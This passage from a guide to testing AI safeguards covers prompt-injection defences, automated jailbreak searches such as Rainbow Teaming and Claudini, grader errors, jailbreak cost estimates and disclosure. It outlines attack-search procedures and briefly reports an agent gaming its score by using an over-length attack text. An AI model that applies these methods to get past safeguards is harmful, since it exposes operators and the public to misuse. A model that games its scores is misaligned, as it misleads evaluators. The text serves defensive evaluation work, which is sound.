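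Labels can also describe what the user asked for. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection and grouped the results by how much the user's request left open. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves nothing open. If the user asks to pay the bill in a certain file, the file determines the amount and the recipient. If the user asks to do everything on a to-do list, whoever wrote the list chooses even the actions.

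On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every static attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. The rate was 17% for fully specified requests and 54% for requests that left the action open. Judging by the percentages, the second group may contain as few as 24 cases, but the difference is too large to be chance. PIGuard looks for text that resembles an instruction, and when the user has told the agent to follow a document, an injection can pass as ordinary content. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which instead restrict what the agent may do, kept attack success at or below 11% in every group. PIGuard's 28% average is too optimistic for an operator whose users often give open-ended tasks.

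A detailed map of a defence's weaknesses divides the test results into small groups, which can produce false alarms. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a set of 1,849 prompts that covers eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics, an average of fewer than 12 prompts for each of the 160 combinations. If every combination had ten prompts and a true attack success rate of 5%, about two of the 160 would show a rate of 30% or more by chance. A tester should therefore treat a high rate in a small group as a possible weakness and test that group again with new inputs.

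The map is more useful if it also records how serious each failure was. Oathout and colleagues at the data company Scale AI have graders score the request before they read the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent. The graders then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm.

A map of weaknesses is more useful if it also records how easily each input got through. In one round of experiments for *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), two models each complied at least once with 22 of 100 forbidden requests. For those requests, the median number of successes in 100 attempts was 8 on one model and 5 on the other. A map that recorded only whether each request had ever worked would have shown the two models as equal.

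### Finding the cause of a failure

Before searching for weaknesses at random, the tester can list what input each part of the defence uses and what must be true of that input for the part to work, then design a test for each of these assumptions. Most of the assumptions in this table have failed in tests described earlier.

| What the defence does | What it assumes | A test of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
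| A guard reads the text of a prompt | The text contains the harmful request | Put the request in an image |
| A filter removes text that resembles an instruction | Injections resemble instructions | Use injections that resemble ordinary data |
| A guard judges each message separately | A single message reveals the harm | Spread the request over several messages |
| A ranking favours documents that agree | Most of the documents are genuine | Raise the share of false documents |
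| A detector checks the blank border of an image | Ordinary images have blank borders | Use photographs |

*ASTRA* (2025), an automated tester of AI coding assistants, shows how much a systematic search can add. In one round, its developers used prompt categories they had chosen by rule of thumb and succeeded 22% of the time against one defended assistant. In the next round, they searched the space of possible requests systematically and succeeded over 90% of the time. The comparison was not controlled. The assistants were anonymous, so the developers matched them between rounds by the wording of their refusals, and the assistant may have changed in the meantime. Still, the increase is so large that the first search probably missed a great deal.

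Once a test finds a failure, the tester should search hardest near it, changing one feature at a time to see which changes stop the attack. In the invented example, suppose the tester translates the 30 successful files into English and most of the attacks fail. They also fail when the tester pastes the original text into a message. The tester then reads the code and finds that the system translates messages into English before the guard checks them, but does not translate files.

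All 30 failures therefore have one cause. Failures that look alike can also have different causes. A practical way to sort failures by cause is to make the narrowest repair that stops one of them, then check which others it stops.

### Searching for varied failures

An automated attacker that tries only to succeed tends to find one trick and repeat it. Quality-diversity search instead looks for the best solution of each kind. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used it to find jailbreaks. They set up a grid of ten types of harm by ten styles of attack, in which each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats these steps:

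1. Pick a prompt from the grid at random and choose a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to suit the destination's type of harm and style of attack.
3. Discard the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one.
4. Send it to the model under test, and have another language model compare the reply with the reply to the prompt already in the destination cell.
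5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the cells in the grid held a prompt that worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The share of all attempts that worked may have been much smaller. The models are old, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the rates.

When Samvelyan and colleagues left out the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search put nearly the same prompts in many cells. The overlap in the prompts' wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have chosen the version that found less varied prompts.

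The Rainbow Teaming paper also compares its method with PAIR, an attack that works on one forbidden request at a time. Both methods used the same rewriting model. PAIR drew harmful replies to 11 of 100 requests with 2,000 prompts, and Rainbow Teaming to 41 with 1,000 prompts. A different grader counted only one request for PAIR and seven for Rainbow Teaming. Searching for variety found more weaknesses under both graders, but the number found depends heavily on the grader.

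The method varies only the features the tester puts in the grid, so a search over types of harm and styles of attack would be unlikely to reveal that a chatbot fails on files in other languages. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains several specialised attackers instead of one and reports broader coverage, but it too uses a grid of risk categories and attack styles. The failure map's labels and the list of assumptions are good sources of further features.

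### Repairing one cause and attacking again

Developers should fix one cause at a time. If they make several changes at once and false refusals rise, they won't know which change to reverse.

In the invented example, the developer could have the system translate files before the guard reads them, or could train the guard on the 30 successful attacks. Either repair might stop all 30, but the second may only teach the guard to recognise those files. To check, the tester needs new attacks that exploit the same weakness but look different, such as other requests in other languages. The tester also needs harmless files that look like the attacks, because the guard may have learned to block every file that isn't in English.

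Attacks held out from training can still be too easy a test if they come from a search run before the model was trained to refuse such attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against one Llama 2 model and got 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse 1,200 of these and kept 300 for testing. They then ran the search again on the trained model.

| Test | Success before training | Success after training |
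|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts kept back from the first searches | 92% | 0.3% |
| A new search | 92% | 39% |

The 300 prompts were new to the model, but the search had fitted them to the model before training, so they had become static attacks. Training made the model harder to attack, but far less so than one might infer from the 0.3%.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes defences for AI agents that develop automatically from observed failures. One version, whose rules check only the agent's actions, did less well against adaptive attacks. The paper explains that such rules may miss attacks that change their surface form or spread the risk over time.

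Repeating this cycle can eventually remove a weakness even if it becomes harder to find, as *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows mathematically. If a weakness that is still open in round t has at least a chance q_t of repair in that round, then

P(still open after n rounds) ≤ (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

If the chances of finding a weakness in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the upper bound on the chance that it remains unfound is 1% after 99 rounds and keeps falling towards zero. If the chance of finding it instead halves each round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8), the bound never falls below about 29%, so the developer has no guarantee of ever finding the weakness. A weakness that no tester's method can detect has a zero chance of being found in every round, which is a good reason to combine automated tests, human testers and reports of real incidents.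 The result also assumes that a repaired weakness stays repaired, but a later update to the model may undo the repair.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists who count the species in a forest from a limited sample also have to estimate how many they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to software testing, with each kind of program behaviour as a species. The Good–Turing estimate, one of the simplest, is

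chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The idea is that kinds seen only once suggest how many rarer ones remain.

Suppose 1,000 attacks reveal nine kinds of failure, six of them only once. The chance that the next attack reveals a tenth kind is only about 0.6%, but somebody who makes another 1,000 similar attempts has about a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.994^1000) of finding at least one new kind.

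Böhme checked such estimates on six programs, using more than eight months of computing time. They became more accurate as testing continued, even though the testing tool adapted to its results instead of sampling at random. However, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. An attacker with a new technique samples from a different population, so the estimate does not apply to them.

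A discovery curve plots similar information. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, plots the share of tasks on which an attacker has succeeded after trying one strategy, two strategies and so on. If two systems end at the same attack success rate, the one that fails earlier has a larger area under its curve. A flattening curve may mean that few weaknesses remain or that the attacker has run out of ideas.

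Another method uses the overlap between two independent testers. If they find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses, with m in common, the Chapman estimate of the total, as given in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), is

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If one tester finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 9 are the same, the estimated total is 21 × 16 / 10 − 1, or about 33. Together they have found 26, so about seven remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from animals they catch twice, and software inspectors have long used it to estimate the number of defects.

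The formula assumes that the testers work independently, that every weakness is equally easy to find, that the system stays the same, and that the testers can tell when they have found the same weakness. If they count one weakness as two because their reports describe it differently, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies the method to incomplete records of AI agents' actions, lists six conditions for using it.

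The assumption that all weaknesses are equally hard to find causes the most trouble. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, and each of two testers has a 90% chance of finding each of 30 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 70 hard ones. On average, each tester finds 34, with 25 in common, so together they find 43. The formula then gives an estimated total of 46, which would leave three weaknesses to find, when 57 actually remain.

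A tester can be thorough on some kinds of flaw and miss others entirely. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk compared language models with its own code scanner. Of the flaws the scanner had flagged, Claude Opus 4.6 found every database injection but none of those that let one website forge a user's requests to another. Because the scanner set the reference list, the results are a poor guide to which tool is better.

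All of these estimates are less reliable when attackers can deliberately look for the rare weaknesses that ordinary testing misses and share what they find. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that few weaknesses remain, though a high one is still a good reason to keep testing.

### Who should search

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini and colleagues tested how well AI agents could carry out such attacks. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published image defences, taken from real research code, and 24 that Google had rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter them. It succeeds if its changes cut the defence's accuracy by more than half.

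The table combines figures from the first version of the paper with later ones that Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025.

| Attacker | Teaching-style defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

A test on the teaching-style code alone would have greatly overestimated these agents and ranked the first two in the wrong order. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a form it could attack. It computed gradients for 22 of them, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and a multi-step attack work on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

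The agent never found the right repair when a defence's gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction. Tramèr and colleagues had thought this part of the work needed a person, so in early 2025 the evidence still supported their view.

Their claim no longer holds in general. The attacker in *AutoDojo* works without human help. A language model receives the scores of earlier injections, infers what kind of defence is probably present and writes a new injection. It repeats this for six rounds. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 23% for the best of four earlier automated attacks with the same number of tries.

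*Claudini* (2026) goes further and has AI agents write the attack algorithms. The agents start with more than 30 published gradient attacks and their results, then repeatedly propose and test new versions. The best earlier method succeeded on 48% of forbidden requests about dangerous weapons against an open guard model from OpenAI, while the agents' methods succeeded on 75% and 80% in two separate runs. Other algorithms the agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded every time against the larger version of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even after automatic tuning.

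The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. After one agent stopped finding real improvements, it began to game the score, for example by using a longer attack text than the rules allowed. This did not help on requests it had not seen, so an automated search needs a separate test set. All of these attacks require the model's weights.

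*Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence. That seems right when the tester has the model's weights, but surviving an automated attacker proves little if the attacker is weak. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, tried *AutoDojo* on a DeepSeek model but left out the results because the attack did little better than the original static ones. The paper was right to look for a stronger attack, but it should still have reported the weak result.

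Different automated attackers also find different failures. On one set of 41 scenarios, *AutoPI* (2026) broke 14, including two that neither of two other attackers broke. Those attackers broke 16 and 15 in total. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model in the study, *AutoPI* broke 6 of 97 scenarios and the other two broke 5 each.

A sensible division of labour is to have automated attackers search the whole attack space and people examine the defence's assumptions, especially those that no existing attack tests. At least some of these people should come from outside the team that built the defence.

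### When to stop

One successful attack may refute the claim, but a developer who wants to repair the system needs the search to continue. The tester should set a budget in advance, at least as large as the one the claim allows an attacker. When it runs out, the tester can stop if they have tested every assumption on the list, given several different families of attack a fair share of the budget, and found no new cause of failure in the last part of the search. If a new cause turns up near the end, the search should continue, because a breakthrough can come late, as it did in Anthropic's public demonstration.

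Expressing the attack budget in money makes the result easier to interpret. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and had a program recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, it cost $58 to find a jailbreak that was universal in every domain and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the same method would need more than $14,000 to find one.

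Those figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. On some models, expert jailbreakers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A tester who stops at a certain cost should therefore say what kind of attacker that cost applies to.

### Disclosing a weakness that stays open

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper, offered them code or adversarial examples to check, and then published the code. This works well for research defences, which are usually not in use yet. *Claudini* also released its attacks, arguing that the weaknesses exist anyway and that secrecy helps only the attackers who would find them. That argument is weaker for a system in use, because publishing a working attack before the weakness is fixed helps people who could not have found it themselves.

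FAR.AI was more cautious. It published its cost figures, a taxonomy of jailbreaks and excerpts from real ones, but withheld some attacks.

The developer of a live system needs the exact inputs, the version tested, the success rate over repeated attempts and the suspected cause. Others who rely on the system need to know which group of inputs is affected, how serious the failures are, how much effort it took to cause them and whether a repair is coming. They rarely need the attack itself. In the invented example, a company that uses the chatbot could switch off file uploads until the developer adds translation, but only if somebody tells it that the guard cannot handle files in other languages.

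Naming the affected group also helps attackers somewhat. The risk is small if the technique is already well known, as with some of FAR.AI's building blocks, which anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. For a new technique, the tester can warn affected operators privately and publish the details after the repair. If the developer decides not to repair the weakness, the evaluation should give the reason, any measure that limits the harm, and a date for retesting.

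Researchers disagree about where to report such weaknesses. Some want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues against this, because attackers use whichever route is easiest and a system can be vulnerable even if each component is secure on its own. The untranslated files are an example, since the guard and the translator both work correctly and the fault is in how the developer connected them.

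## Scoring, uncertainty and the final report

Most testers of language models use another language model to grade the replies, because there are too many for people to read. The attack success rate therefore includes the grader's mistakes.

### How graders go wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automated graders on 596 responses that people had already labelled. One grader was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small general-purpose chat models. Precision is the share of the grader's recorded successes that people confirm, and recall is the share of real successes that the grader finds. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the true success rate, which was 45% based on the human labels.

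| Grader | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore support a claim that attacks usually work or that they rarely do. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, so better wording might have improved the models' results.

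Graders report too many successful attacks when they count harmless answers as successes. A model asked how to steal card data may instead explain how to protect it, which is not a refusal but does not help the attacker. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, used four labels to separate such cases. With Claude Opus 5 as the grader, 58.7% of 900 responses were not refusals, but only 22.0% complied with the request. Guard models can be poor graders for a similar reason. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that LlamaGuard marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

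Graders also miss real successes, often because the attack has changed the style of the answer. Bin Safi gave the same 900 responses to eight graders, and the share they labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none compliant, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 19.9% compliant. The small models put most of the answers they missed into the "evasive" category, which is meant for replies that use fiction or general overviews to avoid giving harmful detail. Many jailbreak prompts request those formats, so the small models probably classified the answers by format even when they contained harmful detail.

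Gao tested this weakness by adding harmless framing around harmful answers. The three chat models reversed between 57% and 100% of their correct verdicts. The trained classifier reversed only 3%, but an attack that used its weights fooled it on 21 of 30 answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that a change of style alone could raise a grader's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points.

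Some graders decline to judge a response. Testers should not count these cases as failed attacks, since most such cases in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study came from successful attacks.

The grader's instructions also affect the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the same instructions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each to the same responses. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the most sensitive to the change in instructions, with a range of 39.6 percentage points across all models, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests. The safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks, but those in the middle often changed order.

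A carefully written definition of harm may not solve the problem. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition that differed from their default notion of safety.

### Validating a grader

The tester can measure a grader's errors in five steps:

1. Write down what counts as success, with borderline examples. Have the human labellers practise on a few shared responses and settle their disagreements.
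2. Draw one random sample from the successes the grader recorded and another from the failures. Both should come from the evaluation itself, because graders can do little better than chance on unfamiliar attacks, models or data, according to Zhang's summary of *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026).
3. Have people label the samples without seeing the grader's verdicts, and have at least two people label some of the same responses independently.
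4. Run the grader several times on each response, and send split verdicts and refusals to a person.
5. Publish the error rates and use them to correct the attack success rate.

Repeated judgements matter most for small groups of responses. Bin Safi's reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave inconsistent judgements on 12.1% of one set of responses over three runs. The errors largely cancelled out, so the overall compliance rate varied by only 0.4 points, but a result based on 20 responses could have changed a lot.

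Simple agreement between graders can be misleading. On Bin Safi's second set, the small model that never found a compliant answer still agreed with the reference grader on 78% of responses, because most were plain refusals. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random in the proportions it actually used. The small model labelled 80% of responses as refusals and 20% as evasive, while the reference grader labelled 72% as refusals and 13% as evasive. Chance agreement is therefore 0.80 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.13, or about 0.60, and κ is 0.18/0.40, or 0.45.

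That is a mediocre score, but it doesn't show that one grader never used a label. A table of how often each grader used each label does show this, and Bin Safi recommends always publishing one. High agreement with people is not enough either, because *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that the graders that agreed with people most were not necessarily the hardest to mislead with surface features.

To correct the attack success rate, let m be the measured rate, c the share of recorded successes that people confirm, and d the share of recorded failures that people count as successes. Then

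true rate ≈ m · c + (1 − m) · d

If the measured success rate is 20%, and human reviewers confirm 90% of the successes but find that 10% of the failures were really successes, the corrected rate is 18% + 8%, or 26%. Gao suggests multiplying the measured rate by the confirmed share alone, which here lowers the estimate to 18% when it should rise. Gao acknowledges that this shortcut suits only graders that miss very few successes.

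*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, describes one of the more thorough validations of an automated grader. Five people labelled 600 responses. A fifth of the responses received a second label, and the labellers agreed well (κ = 0.80). The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

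Those figures probably overstate the grader's accuracy somewhat. The team did a second, blind review of only the 84 responses where the grader and the first human label disagreed, so the review could only improve the grader's score. The sample also included 200 responses from two well-defended models, but none was a real success in the final labels, so the validation does not show how often the grader misses successes against strong defences.

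### What the numbers can support

Suppose an attack fails in all 300 independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance equal to 5% gives p ≈ 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of attempts.

The bound applies only to that attack, on requests like those tested. A different attack may succeed every time. The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester made 30 attempts on each of ten requests, the sample contains only ten requests, and up to about 26% of similar requests could still be vulnerable (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

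The margin of error is also wide when only a few attempts succeed. Three successes in 300 attempts give a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.9%.

The average success rate per attempt is not enough to predict the success rate after many attempts, which is another reason to report the success rate at several points within the budget. If every request has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts on each will succeed on about 63% of requests (1 − 0.999^1000). If a tenth of requests have a 1% chance per attempt and the rest never work, the average is still 0.1%, but the same attacker will succeed on only about 10% of requests.

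Success rates measured with different retry limits are not comparable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. The other columns are calculated from these rates, assuming that attempts are independent and all requests are equally vulnerable.

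| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

Comparing the first model's rate after ten attempts with the second's after one would rank them in the wrong order. Comparing rates based on different success criteria causes the same problem. In Bin Safi's first set, counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a rate nearly three times as high as counting only compliance, with the same responses and the same grader.

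### The cost of breaking a system

A cost estimate combines the success rate and the number of attempts. For the FAR.AI leaderboard, Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. They tried each candidate on eight forbidden requests in each domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran the full set of 72 to see whether it reached the 75% needed to count as universal.

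The estimated cost to an attacker is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried per universal jailbreak

with an increase if the successful candidates are near-copies of each other. As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs $0.02 and the first test takes eight attempts. If 5% of candidates pass and need 95 more attempts each, the average is 12.75 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 200 is universal, finding one costs about 200 × 12.75 × $0.02, or $51.

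| System, July 2026 | Universal among 1,000 random candidates | Universal among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The difference between the first two systems and the last two is far too large to be an accident of the method. The $14,200 figure is much less informative because it comes from applying the rule of three to a search that found nothing. It is also the same for Grok 4.5 on biology alone. The figure therefore reflects the size of the search and cannot show which of the last two systems is stronger.

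The grader's errors also affect these results. In biology it missed a third of real successes, so a jailbreak that worked on every request would be expected to score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. This may be part of the reason random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four systems. However, ten of the expert's candidates did reach the threshold on the older Grok 4.3, and the estimate of the grader's errors in biology is based on only 60 real successes.

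The dollar amounts depend on how the attacker works. If the attacker skips the quick first test, the median cost per domain rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The systems ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

A money figure also leaves out a lot. These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and all the attacks were static. The adaptive attack on Constitutional Classifiers described earlier cost about $330 in queries, but took months to develop. The price per attempt is the developer's own list price, so a company that halved its prices would halve its measured cost to break without changing its safeguards. The figure excludes the risk of a ban, and it covers only the first person to find a jailbreak, since others can copy it for free. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the forbidden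 answers were accurate.

Davies instead measures how long an attack takes an expert, and reports five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Hours reflect skill better than query fees do, but they depend on who the experts are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Such a rating would complement estimates of time or money, because a jailbreak that is easy to find but yields nothing useful matters less than one that is hard to find but yields a working weapon.

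### Robustness and ordinary use

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index meant to keep a model from scoring well by refusing everything. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. The harmless requests cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, which makes them a much better test than requests on unrelated subjects.

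A combined score can still hide the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In a hypothetical index that gives refusals twice the weight of answers, a model that refuses every harmful request and answers 40% of harmless ones scores 80, the same as a model that refuses 85% and answers 70%. The first would make a poor chemistry tutor because it would leave too many harmless questions unanswered. Reports should therefore print both rates next to any combined score.

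Even a low false refusal rate can affect many people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a guard model catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Carlini and colleagues note that any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and errors do little harm. An operator may reasonably accept many more false refusals if a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

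For a defence that can reject inputs, they recommend plotting the share of attacks it catches against the share of ordinary inputs it rejects, at every threshold. Readers can then choose the threshold that suits their use. The tester should design a new attack for each threshold, since an attack that aims just below one threshold may fail at a stricter one only because nobody adjusted it.

### Certified defences

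A certified defence gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks cannot do. It comes with a proof that no permitted change to certain test inputs can alter their label, and the bound is the share of test inputs that the proof covers.

The two-pixel classifier from the section on building attacks gives a simple example. Its loss is 10(a − 0.5)(b + 0.2) − 0.6, the image has a = 0.48 and b = 0.60, and the classifier is wrong when the loss is above zero. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.08, a is at most 0.56 and b is at most 0.68. The loss is then at most 10 × 0.06 × 0.88 − 0.6, or about −0.07, so no attack within that limit can make the classifier wrong on this image.

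A real network has too many steps for such an exact calculation, so most proofs use rougher bounds. The same loss, multiplied out, is 10ab + 2a − 5b − 1.6. A rough method might take the worst case of each term separately, using the largest b in the first term and the smallest in the third. That gives an upper bound of 0.73, which is above zero, so the method cannot certify the image even though it is safe. The method succeeds only for limits up to about 0.04, less than half the true limit of about 0.088.

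A report on a certified defence should give both the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack for the same model and limit, because the true robust accuracy lies between them. For example, if a proof covers 400 of 1,000 images and the best attack leaves 550 correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. If an attack pushes accuracy below the certified figure, either the proof or the attack contains a mistake.

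Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but point out that a proof covers only the inputs it was computed for, so it does not guarantee that the next image will be safe. In 2019 the best uncertified defences also appeared far more robust than anything researchers could certify. Chatbots present a more basic obstacle, because a proof needs an exact definition of both the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs.

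### How developers and official bodies report tests

According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor. Such comparisons can show progress, but a model can improve greatly on a very weak predecessor and still be easy to break.

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to make such reports more systematic. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case to the five-step process described earlier. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. To write one, a developer has to state the assumptions that connect a test result to a decision. For instance, "nobody found a universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours" supports releasing a model only if real attackers are unlikely to spend longer or the operator would notice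 them and respond in time.

The law is also starting to shape these reports. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is narrower and lists known types of attack that every leading model should withstand. Failing the standard is strong evidence that a model's safeguards are weak, but passing it is only weak evidence that they are good.

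### A checklist for readers

The questions below come mainly from Carlini and colleagues' checklist, with additions for language models. Some of the strongest defences at the time did not satisfy every item on it, so a bad answer is only a reason to look more closely.

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Does the claim say what the attacker wants, knows, may change and may spend? | No result could contradict the claim |
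| Did someone design an attack for this defence and run it on the whole system? | The tests used only published attacks, or only those used in training |
| How well does the system work when nobody attacks it? | The report omits clean accuracy or false refusals |
| Can others run the defence? | The code is missing, or the released model differs from the tested one |
| Do the results make sense as the attack gets stronger? | Accuracy stays high however much the attacker may change |
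| Does the report give the attacks' settings and show that more effort stopped helping? | The attack ran for a few steps or queries, with no reason given |
| Do the attacks differ from each other, and does the score take the worst case for each input? | Several near-identical attacks, each with its own average |
| Has a new attack been tried on a defence that is known to be weak? | Nobody has seen the attack succeed |
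| Are the comparisons fair? | The rival defence is already broken, or scores far below its published figure |
| Who graded the answers, and who checked the grader? | No human labels, error rates or exact instructions |
| How many independent requests and attempts does each figure rest on? | A rate without a sample size or a retry limit |

The first five questions deserve the most time, because Carlini and colleagues list these kinds of fault among those that can completely invalidate a claim. Faults under most of the later questions can be just as damaging, as with the grader that found no successes in 900 responses, but readers can sometimes correct for them using the published data.
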